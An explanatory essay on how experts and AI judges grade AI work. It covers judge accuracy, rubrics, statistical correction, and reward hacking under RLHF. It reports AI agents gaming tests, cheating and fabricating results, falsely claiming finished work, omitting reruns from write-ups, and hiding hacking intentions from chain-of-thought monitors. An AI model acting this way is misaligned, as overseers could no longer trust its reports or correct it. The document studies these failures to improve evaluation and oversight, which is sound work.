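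Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI tried a more general judge on the professional tasks in GDPval. A version of GPT-5 compared each AI product with the human one, as the experts had done. It agreed with an expert 65.7% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. The gap is larger than it looks, because a judge that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50% on this measure. Under the assumptions that put an expert's accuracy at 82%, the judge would be right about 74% of the time.

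The judge was also less reliable on the work of OpenAI's own more capable models, which Patwardhan and colleagues connect to evidence that models often favour their own output. The judge could not reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, for instance because it had no internet access, so they excluded them. They still recommend human experts for grading.

*BIABench* (Pan, Panzeri and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 16 analyses of microscope images taken from published biology studies. An AI judge, Claude Sonnet 5, used expert-written rubrics to assess how each agent worked, including its choice of tools and quality checks. A cell biologist then graded 20 of the attempts without seeing the judge's verdicts. On the 922 criteria that both decided, they agreed 87% of the time, and the judge's pass rate was only two points higher than the biologist's, though averages like these can conceal the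 errors that matter most.

However, the judge passed 27% of the criteria that the biologist failed. It also failed 7% of those the biologist passed, and because the biologist passed far more criteria than they failed, the two kinds of error nearly cancelled out. The judge is therefore good enough to estimate an average score, but someone who relied on it to catch bad work would miss more than a quarter of the problems the biologist caught.

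Even a perfect copy of the biologist would not have been enough to identify correct results. Pan and colleagues also compared each agent's results with those of the original study. The judge's scores for how an agent had worked were a poor guide to whether its results were right, and in the 20 attempts the biologist graded, the biologist's own scores were no better (a correlation of −0.03). Twenty attempts is a small sample, and a well-documented analysis has some value even when its result is wrong. Still, neither set of scores would have given a company much help in deciding which results to trust.

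### Errors that no criterion covers

A rubric replaces the question "Is this good?" with narrower ones that are easier to answer. For the blood-pressure trial, a statistician might require the plan to state the number of patients per group, name one endpoint and explain how to handle patients who drop out. A plan could meet all three requirements and still take its expected dropout rate from a study that doesn't exist.

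Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, tested how often medical rubrics miss such errors. They took AI answers to questions from three medical benchmarks and had a model insert one error into each, such as a wrong dose, an invented study or a dangerous combination of drugs. An AI judge scored both versions of each answer with the benchmark's own rubric. Twelve clinical reviewers examined 117 of the pairs, and in 80% of their reviews they concluded that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

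On all three benchmarks, the most common result was a tie. The rubrics of OpenAI's HealthBench did best, but even there, the share of pairs in which the original answer scored higher was only about 20 percentage points above the share in which it scored lower. The rubrics scored the original higher in most pairs for only three of the 13 types of error. Wrong doses and thresholds, such as a blood-pressure target of 135/85 instead of 130/80, were among the errors they detected least often, although the reviewers all agreed that such errors could change a patient's care.

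A longer rubric helps only if one of its criteria covers the fact that is wrong. When Farrow and colleagues added a criterion for each type of error, the judge caught 91% of the invented evidence and 62% of the wrong treatments, but they had to know in advance which errors to look for. The judge also flagged genuine studies as invented, especially those that appeared after its training data ended. In another test, a model searched for evidence on each claim in answers that the rubrics had scored as ties. It flagged about 78% of the inserted errors, but it also flagged something in 55% of the original answers. Some of those flags may have been correct, since nobody had verified the originals.

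The evaluator also has to decide how to combine the criteria into a score. Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, turned instructors' solutions to business-school cases into rubrics for 615 questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 88% with partial credit but met every criterion on only 50% of the questions. Partial credit is reasonable for an essay that omits a minor point, but misleading for a trial plan whose only unmet criterion is the choice of endpoint.

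### Judges that do not know the answer

A judge without a correct answer to compare against has to rely on its own knowledge. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had finance professionals write 160 difficult questions with reference answers, and added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark. Human experts marked 1,200 AI answers to these questions as right or wrong. AI judges then had to pick the right answer from pairs in which one was right and one was wrong.

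With GPT-4o as the judge, agreement with the experts (kappa) was 0.78 on questions it could answer itself. On questions it had got wrong, kappa was 0.30, and it fell to 0.16 when the judge used its own answer as the reference. When the judge was given a correct answer written by an expert, kappa rose to 0.83.

The models in this study are old, and current ones would answer many more of the questions. But companies most need help grading answers at the limit of what their models can do, where a judge of the same generation will probably fail on many of the same questions.

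When the judges graded single answers, they did worse with a subtly wrong reference (average kappa 0.21) than with no reference (0.46). AI-written references that experts had checked worked nearly as well as expert-written ones, with a kappa of 0.61 compared with 0.69. Checking references is a good use of scarce expert time, because one verified answer can help to grade any number of responses to the same question. Skipping the check is risky. GPT-4 wrote the original reference answers to the 40 borrowed questions, and Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of them were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning.

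### Why several AI judges are not a panel

Taking a vote among three AI judges instead of relying on one helps only if the judges make different mistakes. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from scientific peer review. In the study, 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers published in *Nature* or its sister journals. They judged whether each criticism was correct, how significant it was, and whether it came with enough evidence. Two scientists independently rated 908 of the criticisms, and three AI judges (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated the same 908.

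| Share of criticisms on which the two agreed | Correctness | Significance | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two scientists | 86% | 60% | 88% |
| An AI judge and a scientist | 82–88% | 54–65% | 85–93% |
| Two AI judges | 89–92% | 85–89% | 91–93% |

On significance, where scientists often differed, the AI judges nearly always gave the same rating as one another. An evaluator who tested the judges one at a time would miss this and could reasonably conclude that any of them could replace a scientist, because each agreed with a scientist about as often as two scientists agreed with each other. Kim and colleagues infer that the AI judges share a standard that does not fully match the scientists', but they have no direct evidence of which standard is closer to the truth.

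The judges can share errors. Kim and colleagues examined the cases in which GPT-5.4 contradicted both scientists on whether a criticism was correct. It rejected 41 sound criticisms, 29 of them from human reviewers, who sometimes wrote loosely. It accepted 13 mistaken ones, 10 of them from AI reviewers, whose comments used precise technical language. Kim and colleagues did not repeat this analysis for the other two judges, but if those judges also treat technical language as a sign of correctness, a vote among the three would confirm the mistake.

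Shared errors limit the accuracy of a majority vote among AI judges, just as they do for a panel of experts. Suppose three AI judges are each right 75% of the time. They give one shared verdict on about two-thirds of items and judge the rest independently, so any two of them agree on 87% of items. Their majority is then right about 78% of the time, compared with 84% if all their errors were independent.

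The AI reviewers in the study also tended to make the same points. Two AI reviewers of a paper made the same criticism in about 21% of the pairs that Kim and colleagues compared, while two human reviewers did so in about 3%. Sixty percent of GPT-5.2's criticisms were correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48% for the best human reviewer of each paper. But a panel of three AI reviewers gave an author only 1.8 such criticisms that no other panel member had made, compared with 3.9 from a panel of three humans. Each AI reviewer was limited to five criticisms, which accounts for some of this gap.

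The leading models learn from much of the same text by similar methods, which probably explains the overlap. Using several of them can still reduce random errors, and an expert should look at any item on which they disagree. When they agree, the evaluator learns little more than from a single judge.

### Correcting many AI grades with a few expert grades

A biased judge can still help a company find out how good its AI systems' work is, provided that experts measure the bias. Suppose an AI judge passes 80% of 10,000 outputs. Experts grade 200 of them, chosen at random, and pass 70%. The judge passed 78% of the same 200, so it is about 8 points too generous, and the corrected estimate is

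80% − (78% − 70%) = 72%

Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. If the 200 outputs are a random sample, the estimate is right on average even if the judge is poor. The judge's quality affects only how precise the estimate is.

Without the judge, the company would estimate the pass rate at 70%, with a standard error (the typical size of the error that comes from the luck of the sample) of

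√(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) ≈ 3.2 points

With the judge, most of the uncertainty comes from outputs on which the judge and the experts differ. Suppose they disagree on 16% of outputs, with the judge too generous on 12% and too strict on 4%. The standard error is then

√((0.16 − 0.08²) / 200 + 0.8 × 0.2 / 10,000) ≈ 2.8 points

The 10,000 AI grades improved the estimate about as much as 68 more expert grades would have. This is a useful saving of about 120 hours of expert time, at the 109 minutes per review that Patwardhan and colleagues measured. If the judge and the experts disagreed on only 8% of outputs, the standard error would be about 2 points, roughly what 550 expert grades alone would give. If they disagreed on more than about 21%, this simple correction would be less precise than using the expert grades alone. Later versions of the method avoid this by giving a poor judge less weight.

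Kim and colleagues used an older correction of the same kind to measure how often reviewers made the same point. They had 65,704 pairs of criticisms to compare, so they used GPT-5.4 as the judge and tested it on 164 pairs that people had labelled. It recognised 87.1% of the true matches and wrongly reported a match for 3.2% of the other pairs. The corrected share of matches is therefore

(judge's share − 3.2%) / (87.1% − 3.2%)

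If the judge reports matches in 6% of pairs, the true share is about 3.3%, and about half of the reported matches are false alarms. A judge with high overall accuracy can therefore be badly wrong about rare cases, and serious errors in AI work are often rare.

This kind of correction fixes the average but doesn't change individual verdicts. It applies only to the outputs the sample came from. If a judge favours one developer's models, as GDPval's judge may have done, a company comparing two models needs a separate expert sample for each. It also needs new samples when the judge changes, and especially when developers train a model on the judge's verdicts, because the model can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. The 72% is an estimate of how much of the work the experts would pass, so it includes any mistakes the experts share.

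### What copying adds to expert judgement

The main advantage of an AI judge is that it can score every output. Experts take about 360 hours to grade 200 outputs and would need about 18,000 hours to grade all 10,000. The judge can also pick out the worst outputs for experts to examine.

The judge can also be more consistent than a group of tired reviewers if it is used carefully. Kim and colleagues found that when GPT-5.4 graded all the criticisms of a paper in one session, its early conclusions influenced how it graded later items. In one case, some of a human reviewer's comments seemed to be about a different paper, and the judge dismissed that reviewer's other comments for the same reason, including some about the right paper. Grading each item in a separate session should prevent this.

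A copy can even be more accurate than the expert it imitates because it is more consistent, as was true of most of Goldberg's formulas. But Goldberg could show this only because he knew the patients' actual diagnoses.

When no such outcome is available, a tuned judge has no more authority than the experts who supplied its labels. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that another equally qualified panel might have produced different labels. A judge tuned to one of the three psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study would apply that psychiatrist's view of a good reply to millions of conversations, but this would not make the other two psychiatrists wrong.

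An AI system can still notice something that the experts missed. In the study by Kim and colleagues, no human reviewer had raised about a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms. The scientists rated 82% of these as correct, but they first had to check them against the papers.

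## What happens when AI is trained to win expert approval

A company can use its experts' grades, or an AI judge that copies them, both to measure the quality of its AI systems' work and to train the systems to earn higher grades. Training makes a system produce more of whatever the judge rates highly, including work the judge overrates by mistake. A judge who is accurate on ordinary work can therefore be badly wrong about work from a system trained on that judge's grades.

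### The best of a hundred plans

Suppose an AI system drafts 100 analysis plans for the blood-pressure trial, a judge scores them, and the company keeps the plan with the highest score. Each score S is the plan's true quality Q plus the judge's error E:

S = Q + E

Assume quality and error are independent, and each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This judge is reasonably good on ordinary work. Given two random plans, it prefers the better one 75% of the time, about the accuracy estimated earlier for GPT-5 as a judge of GDPval tasks. Its errors average zero, so it is neither too generous nor too strict overall.

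The judge is much too generous to the winner. The variances of quality and error add up to 2, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 values from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, which gives the winning plan a score of about

2.51 × 1.41 ≈ 3.5

Quality and error vary by the same amount, so on average each accounts for half of a high score. The winning plan's true quality is about 1.8, and the judge has overrated it by about the same amount. Fewer than one plan in 20 is overrated by that much, but this plan won partly because of its error.

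Choosing by score was still worthwhile. A plan with a quality of 1.8 is much better than an average one, and even a perfect judge would have found only a 2.5. The danger is that the company believes in an improvement of 3.5. In general, the share of any gain in score that comes from error is

var(E) / (var(Q) + var(E))

The judge's errors account for a larger share of the gain when the candidates are similar in quality. With the same judge, that share would be 80% if true quality had a standard deviation of only 0.5. A judge who was useful when AI output ranged from terrible to excellent may be a poor guide once nearly all of it is competent.

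The normal distribution also makes enormous errors practically impossible, but real judges have blind spots that can produce them. Suppose one plan in 100 contains something that adds 10 points to its score whatever its quality, such as an impressive citation to a nonexistent study. If the company picks the highest-scoring of ten plans, there is about a 10% chance that at least one contains such a feature, and the winner's average quality is about 1.0. If it picks the highest-scoring of 100, the chance rises to 63%, and the winner's average quality falls to about 0.8.

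Errors have heavy tails when very large ones are much more common than in a normal distribution. If the errors have heavy tails and quality does not, then as the number of candidates grows, the expected quality of the highest-scoring plan eventually falls back to that of a plan picked at random, because extremely high scores come almost entirely from extreme errors.

RLHF selects for high scores much more strongly than someone choosing among 100 drafts. It reinforces whatever scored well and repeats the process many times, so a trick that first appeared in one output in a thousand can become routine, even if the system has no intention to deceive anyone. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the developers did not want.

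### Models that learned to convince people

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether ordinary training leads models to mislead human judges, using two tasks with known right answers. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (a few thousand words), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

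For the first task they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of answers to similar questions and the other on the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. For programming they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest of the benchmark's tests. This stood in for human approval, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

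The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering to judge the models' answers. The readers had three minutes per answer, and the students had ten minutes and could run the programs. None of the judges knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF. The table shows the share of wrong answers they approved, on questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

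| Task and source of the reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by between 6 and 14 percentage points, while the share of correct answers barely changed. The judges had not become careless, since the readers used their full three minutes both times and the students spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds compared with 540).

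The models had become better at defending wrong answers. Before training, a model's argument might start by supporting one answer and end by supporting the other. Afterwards its arguments were consistent, and its made-up statistics were more convincing. The programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, which the wrong programs now tended to pass. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier version, but only the trained model's program passed all the student's tests.

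When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for being correct instead, the models got better at the tasks, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The problem was therefore the reward, not reinforcement learning itself.

The models were small even for 2024, and the judges had three minutes, too little time to read such a passage. Even before training, they were wrong about 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The benchmark's answers came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, so people with enough time could tell right answers from wrong ones. The experiment shows that hurried judgements can fail badly when models are trained to win approval. It is weaker evidence about an expert who spends two hours on a report, although two hours may be as inadequate for a month's work as three minutes was for the passage.

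### Overselling work that is hard to check

In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research published the most detailed account of the same problem in recent systems, based on working with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. It is one researcher's experience rather than a measurement. Greenblatt also gives AI agents unusually difficult tasks and lets them run alone for a long time, which probably makes the problems more common than in everyday use.

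On large, loosely specified tasks, Opus 4.5 regularly skipped the harder parts and reported that it had finished. When Greenblatt asked whether it had followed all the instructions, it admitted at once that it hadn't. When Greenblatt required the agent to state that it had completed a checklist before it could stop, it sometimes made the statement without completing the checklist. In another case, several agents worked on the same problem, and one cheated to get a much better result. The agent Greenblatt asked to combine their work described the approaches without pointing out the cheating, though it confirmed the cheating when asked.

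A second AI system, acting as reviewer, caught some of this but often believed the first system's write-up. Greenblatt found that a reviewer's rating could be surprisingly unrelated to real progress, partly because agents that cheated got less done but looked better. The selection model predicts this when the company keeps the highest-rated of several runs.

Greenblatt guesses that the behaviour comes from training on tasks that graders could not check well, where leaving out a difficult part earned a higher reward than visibly failing at it. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* offers some indirect support. As a model was trained to improve its abilities, it increasingly followed hints about what would be rewarded over direct instructions.

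Developers' own tests also find cheating. One method uses coding tasks with no honest solution, so any apparent success must be a cheat and nobody needs to judge the quality of the work. Greenblatt cites a cheating rate of about 20% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on such tasks, even with clear instructions not to cheat, and notes that earlier models did about the same. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results" in the GPT-5.6 system card, the document on safety tests that a developer publishes with a new model.

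Cheating can make a model's abilities almost impossible to measure. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a person. Buntz reports that its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure reliable.

### Reruns that look like progress

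The selection model applies almost literally to an experiment by the research group Epoch AI. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the group asked two AI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a better method for the later stages of training an AI model. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their methods with one that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen.

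Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Both write-ups suggested success. The models had repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a good score, and their transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's did not mention its own.

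If a worthless method's scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average score about 1.5 points better than no method. That score is accurate, but a reader who didn't know about the other nine runs couldn't detect the problem. Both write-ups also described existing ideas as if they were new. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all of the AI's research carefully, which undoes much of the saving from using it.

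### Evidence that models are improving

Leike's *Alignment is not solved* presents the best evidence on the other side. Anthropic tests its models with automated auditing, in which one AI system tries to get the tested model to misbehave, for example by threatening to shut it down, and an AI judge grades the conversation. In these tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, behaved much better than the models from that May, and Opus 4.5 did better still in November. Models from OpenAI and Google improved around the same time. Simple changes to the training data were often enough to improve behaviour. One family of serious misbehaviour fell to about zero with Sonnet 4.5 and had not returned when Leike wrote the essay.

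Opus 4.5 is also one of the two models that Greenblatt complains about. Both accounts can be right, because an audit tests how a model behaves in staged situations that an AI judge can assess, while Greenblatt looked at skipped work in long projects. Leike calls the measure very imperfect and reports little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, despite research on them for much of a year. Some models also recognise when they are being tested, though Leike estimates that this explains only a small part of the improvement.

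Greenblatt expects progress too, and gave about a 70% chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year and about a 45% chance that it would virtually disappear. Those figures apply to tasks about as hard to check as the ones in the account. Greenblatt thinks similar behaviour will very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree, no program can help with checking, and checking is little easier than doing the work.

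Results since then are broadly consistent with this forecast. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

Most models still cheat often on CheatBench, a test by the non-profit Center for AI Safety. Its designers plant an answer where the model can find it and count how often the model uses it. Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026) gives rates from 48% to 82% in September. By October, Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate, at 11%, and the next best model was at 39%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'*. The instructions do not forbid using the planted answer, so some cases may be misunderstandings. One of the benchmark's designers told IT Brew that an instruction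 such as "Do your own work" sometimes helps.

Infobae reports that Fable 5.1 cheated in 5% of certain game tasks and in 100% of tasks such as writing reports or answering complex questions. Games, unlike reports, usually have rules that a program can enforce. This pattern fits Greenblatt's forecast, though it comes from a single model on a single benchmark.

### More careful grades and later grades

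The most direct remedy is to reduce the judge's errors. If three experts score each of the 100 plans and their errors are independent, the error in the average score has a third of the variance of a single expert's error. The top-scoring plan then scores about 2.9 and has a true quality of about 2.2, so error accounts for a quarter of the gain instead of half. At 109 minutes a review, this takes 545 hours, compared with 182 hours for one expert per plan. Training a model requires far more than 100 grades.

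Hiring more experts doesn't remove the mistakes they share. If half of the variance in each expert's error is common to all of them, a third of the winner's score will still be error, however many the company hires. Training then pushes the AI to exploit these shared mistakes, because a trick that fools every expert scores higher than one that fools a third of them.

Grading later, once the outcome is known, can remove these shared errors. A company could, for example, reward a code change only after it has run for three months without breaking anything. This has the usual difficulties with outcomes, and it is also slow compared with how often developers replace their models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 only six weeks after Opus 4.7 (thezvi, *Claude Opus 4.8*), so grades that took three months would have to be used to train a successor. Greenblatt also warns that a sufficiently capable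 system rewarded on later results could learn to make its work look good for longer, for example by tampering with the records that graders will consult.

### Grading the steps

An expert who sees only the finished work may not be able to tell a sound result from a lucky or dishonest one. One remedy is to examine how the system reached it. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, did this with agents solving hacking puzzles whose solution is a secret string. It discovered that agents had found one of the strings in a configuration file, where it had been left by accident. A grader who checked only the answer would have given full marks, because the string was correct.

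*Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* reports that a model trained only on honest solutions to programming problems still became more likely to cheat. The researchers had generated those solutions with a prompt that encouraged cheating, and the reasoning included with them may have passed on that tendency. Half of the reasoning samples mentioned a test case, and 32% stated an intention to pass the tests.

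Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) shows how penalising such reasoning can go wrong. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to catch misbehaviour. Google analysed a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for reward hacking had affected this written reasoning. Words associated with hacking became 61% rarer, but signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4% (figures quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*). If the number of hacks also grew by 26%, the number that the reasoning did not mention roughly quadrupled.

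In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty made the model stop mentioning them. The run was small and the signs of hacking are an indirect measure, but Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI reached a similar conclusion in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). They found that reading a model's reasoning could catch far more hacking than watching its actions and outputs alone, and that strongly penalizing signs of hacking in the reasoning taught the model to hide its intentions there.

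A developer can grade an agent's actions, such as which files it opened, without grading its written reasoning (also called chain of thought, or CoT). However, *[Research Note] Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* reports that pressure on a small model's final answer could also affect its written reasoning. Good steps also do not guarantee a good result. In the earlier test on microscope images, a biologist's scores for how AI agents had worked did not predict whether their results were right.

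### Keeping some checks out of training

An AI system can't adapt to a check that plays no part in its training. In the example of the 100 plans, a second expert who had no say in the choice could score the winner. If this expert's errors are independent of the first judge's, the second score will average 1.8, the plan's true quality, and the drop from 3.5 will show how much of the first score was error. If half of the variance in their errors is shared, the second score will average about 2.7, and the company will still overrate the plan.

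Google follows this principle with the AI systems that monitor its models' reasoning. *Gemini 4 Argon*, by thezvi, quotes Google's explanation that "We avoid training directly against our monitors". When a monitor finds a problem, Google uses the finding to close loopholes in its training tasks. This makes cheating harder without teaching the model which words will alert the monitor.

Such a rule is easy to break by accident. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's written reasoning to the reward in training. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic did not notice it for a long time.

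Developers can also make a check less reliable without training on it. If a company trains ten versions of a model and releases the one that scores best on the reserved check, part of that version's lead will be measurement error. To get an unbiased final measurement, the company has to use a fresh check, and with expert reviewers that means paying for new reviews each time.

A reserved check is also no more reliable than the person who performs it. Wen and colleagues point out that developers usually discover reward hacking by reading a few examples, and that this may fail when the model has learned to convince people, because it may convince the developers too. An AI critic that points out flaws might help them, as the next section discusses. The risk is greatest in AI safety research, where an error that every reviewer misses could affect how developers train and control later systems.

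## Using AI to help experts check AI work

Because many flaws are easier to confirm than to find, an AI model that points them out might let experts judge work they could not judge alone. Researchers have tried this with summaries, code and factual claims. They have also proposed that AI systems argue over a large piece of work until only one small question remains for a person to settle. With either method, the expert depends partly on AI systems, which may have the same faults as the system under review.

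### Critics that point out flaws

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a language model at OpenAI to criticise summaries. People read a summary of one aspect of a long passage and wrote down every flaw they could find. Some also saw up to eight criticisms from the model, which they could use, edit or ignore. This group found about 50% more flaws than people without help, in about the same time.

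Readers might simply have accepted whatever the model suggested. To check, the researchers asked some writers to plant a hard-to-spot flaw in their summaries and record what it was. Readers found the flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with the model's help. The writers considered 73% of the unaided readers' criticisms valid, and 71% of the aided readers'. The extra criticisms were therefore mostly valid, although even readers with the model's help missed more than half of the planted flaws.

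The models could identify poor answers more reliably than they could explain what was wrong with them, and this gap did not shrink in larger models. If a model detects a flaw but cannot describe it, that does not help the reviewer.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) introduced CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to find errors in code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, then rated criticisms partly by whether they caught the bugs. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. When the mistakes were ChatGPT's own, contractors preferred CriticGPT's criticisms to human ones 63% of the time.

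CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs much more often than people did. When human reviewers started from its draft, they often deleted comments but seldom added any. Their reviews were about as thorough as the model's and contained fewer invented bugs, so the reviewers helped mainly by removing false alarms.

The researchers then ran CriticGPT on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a human rater had marked "flawless". When it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the criticism, and in 24% of these cases lowered the rating substantially. Without criticisms, a second rater lowered the rating of a "flawless" answer that much only 6% of the time. Part of the difference comes from selection, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticised. Some reviewers may also have believed a false criticism.

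McAleese and colleagues did not test whether training on AI-assisted reviews produces a better model. They warn that it might not, because an AI critic could remove some human biases but introduce new ones shared by everyone who uses it. Training would then reward the model for exploiting the critic's blind spots instead of the reviewers'.

### Dividing the cases between people and AI

An AI model can also take over the cases that it judges better than people do. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tried this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. The task was to judge whether each of 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, Google's AI model, was accurate. An AI rater that could search the web got 87.7% right. Crowd workers, not selected for skill at checking facts, got 75.1% right individually and 80.6% by majority vote.

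The AI rater judged each sentence 50 times, and the share of those judgements that agreed served as its confidence. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the human majority. If people judge those 280 sentences and the AI judges the rest, overall accuracy becomes

87.7% + (71.3% − 60.5%) × 280 / 1,918 ≈ 89.3%

This is better than either could do alone, and people had to judge only 15% of the sentences. The method worked because the AI's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy, and because people and the AI found different sentences hard. An evaluator would have to check both conditions before using the method for something like trial plans.

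The researchers next tested nine ways of helping people with the difficult sentences. Only one was significantly better than no help, and it was among the least informative. People who saw the AI's search results and selected quotations, but not its conclusion, got 73.3% right, compared with 69.3% for people without help.

Showing people more of the AI's work made them follow it even when it was wrong. When the AI had judged a sentence correctly, people who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When it had misjudged the sentence, people who saw all three were significantly less accurate than people who worked alone. Showing only the evidence raised accuracy to 79.3% when the AI was right and did not measurably lower it when the AI was wrong.

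Combined accuracy reached 91.3% with a majority vote of people who had seen the evidence. Practice may explain some of this gain, since many of these raters had done the task before. In a later round, combined accuracy reached 90.3% with practised raters who had no help. Seeing the evidence no longer made a significant difference to these raters, and seeing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. Experts are probably more like the practised raters than the new ones, so help that works for new crowd workers could harm a statistician's judgement.

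Jain and colleagues could measure all this only because careful human raters had produced reference answers. A company that wants to know whether its own assistant helps its statisticians likewise needs plans whose flaws it already knows.

### Reviewers who already trust the model

People also tend to favour information that supports what they already believe, which is called confirmation bias. In assisted review, a reviewer who expects the AI to be right may look for reasons to agree with it.

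In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) recruited 192 people without specialist knowledge to answer two-choice questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The participants knew the AI model was usually but not always right. They gave an initial answer, questioned the model as much as they liked, and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the model alone was right on 75% of the questions, so they would have done better by copying its answers.

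Half of the participants first read AI-written arguments for both answers. Their final accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, a difference too small to be conclusive. But those who read the arguments moved less towards the model's answer and did better on the questions the model got wrong. The researchers found the advantage on those questions in an unplanned analysis, so the result needs repeating.

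In a second experiment, participants checked long answers from GPT-4 by searching the web, and some also had guidance from the model on how to research its claims. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. A reviewer's growing confidence is therefore weak evidence that an answer has been checked carefully.

Recchia and colleagues recommend comparing any form of assistance with simply accepting the model's answer. They re-examined an earlier, more encouraging experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a model did better than either the people or the model alone. The people probably did well partly because they knew some answers that the model did not. Experts have more of this knowledge than lay people, but it helps less as models learn more.

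### How a debate reduces a thousand checks to one

The assisted reviewer still has to judge the whole piece of work. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a way to avoid this. Two AI systems, usually called Alice and Bob, argue over a question, and a human judge decides who won. Each system's training rewards it only for winning. Suppose Alice claims that the plan for the blood-pressure trial is sound.

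1. Alice supports her claim with ten sub-claims, one of which is that the trial enrols enough patients.
2. Bob disputes that sub-claim, and by doing so accepts the other nine for the purposes of the debate.
3. Alice supports the disputed sub-claim with ten more, including one that about 10% of patients will drop out.
4. Bob disputes the dropout rate.
5. Alice supports it with another ten, including one that 40 of 400 patients dropped out of an earlier trial.
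6. Bob answers that the number was 100. The statistician opens the report of the earlier trial and reads the figure.

With each claim split into ten sub-claims at each of three levels, the full argument for the plan contains 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 final claims. The statistician rules on one of them. If she had checked one at random, and only one were false, she would have had a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it.

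One check can be enough because Bob chooses it. If the ten sub-claims together establish the claim above them, a false claim must rest on at least one false sub-claim. Bob can pick a false sub-claim at each level until he reaches one small enough for a person to recognise as false. If the plan is sound, every claim he could dispute is true, and he loses. Alice's best strategy is then to defend only sound plans. This assumes, as Irving and colleagues put it, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

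A counting problem shows how much less the judge has to check. Suppose Alice claims there are 78,499 prime numbers below one million, when there are 78,498. She must also say how many are in the lower half of the range and how many are in the upper half. These two counts have to add up to her total, so at least one of them is wrong. Bob points to a wrong one, and Alice has to split that half again. After 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to test whether it is prime.

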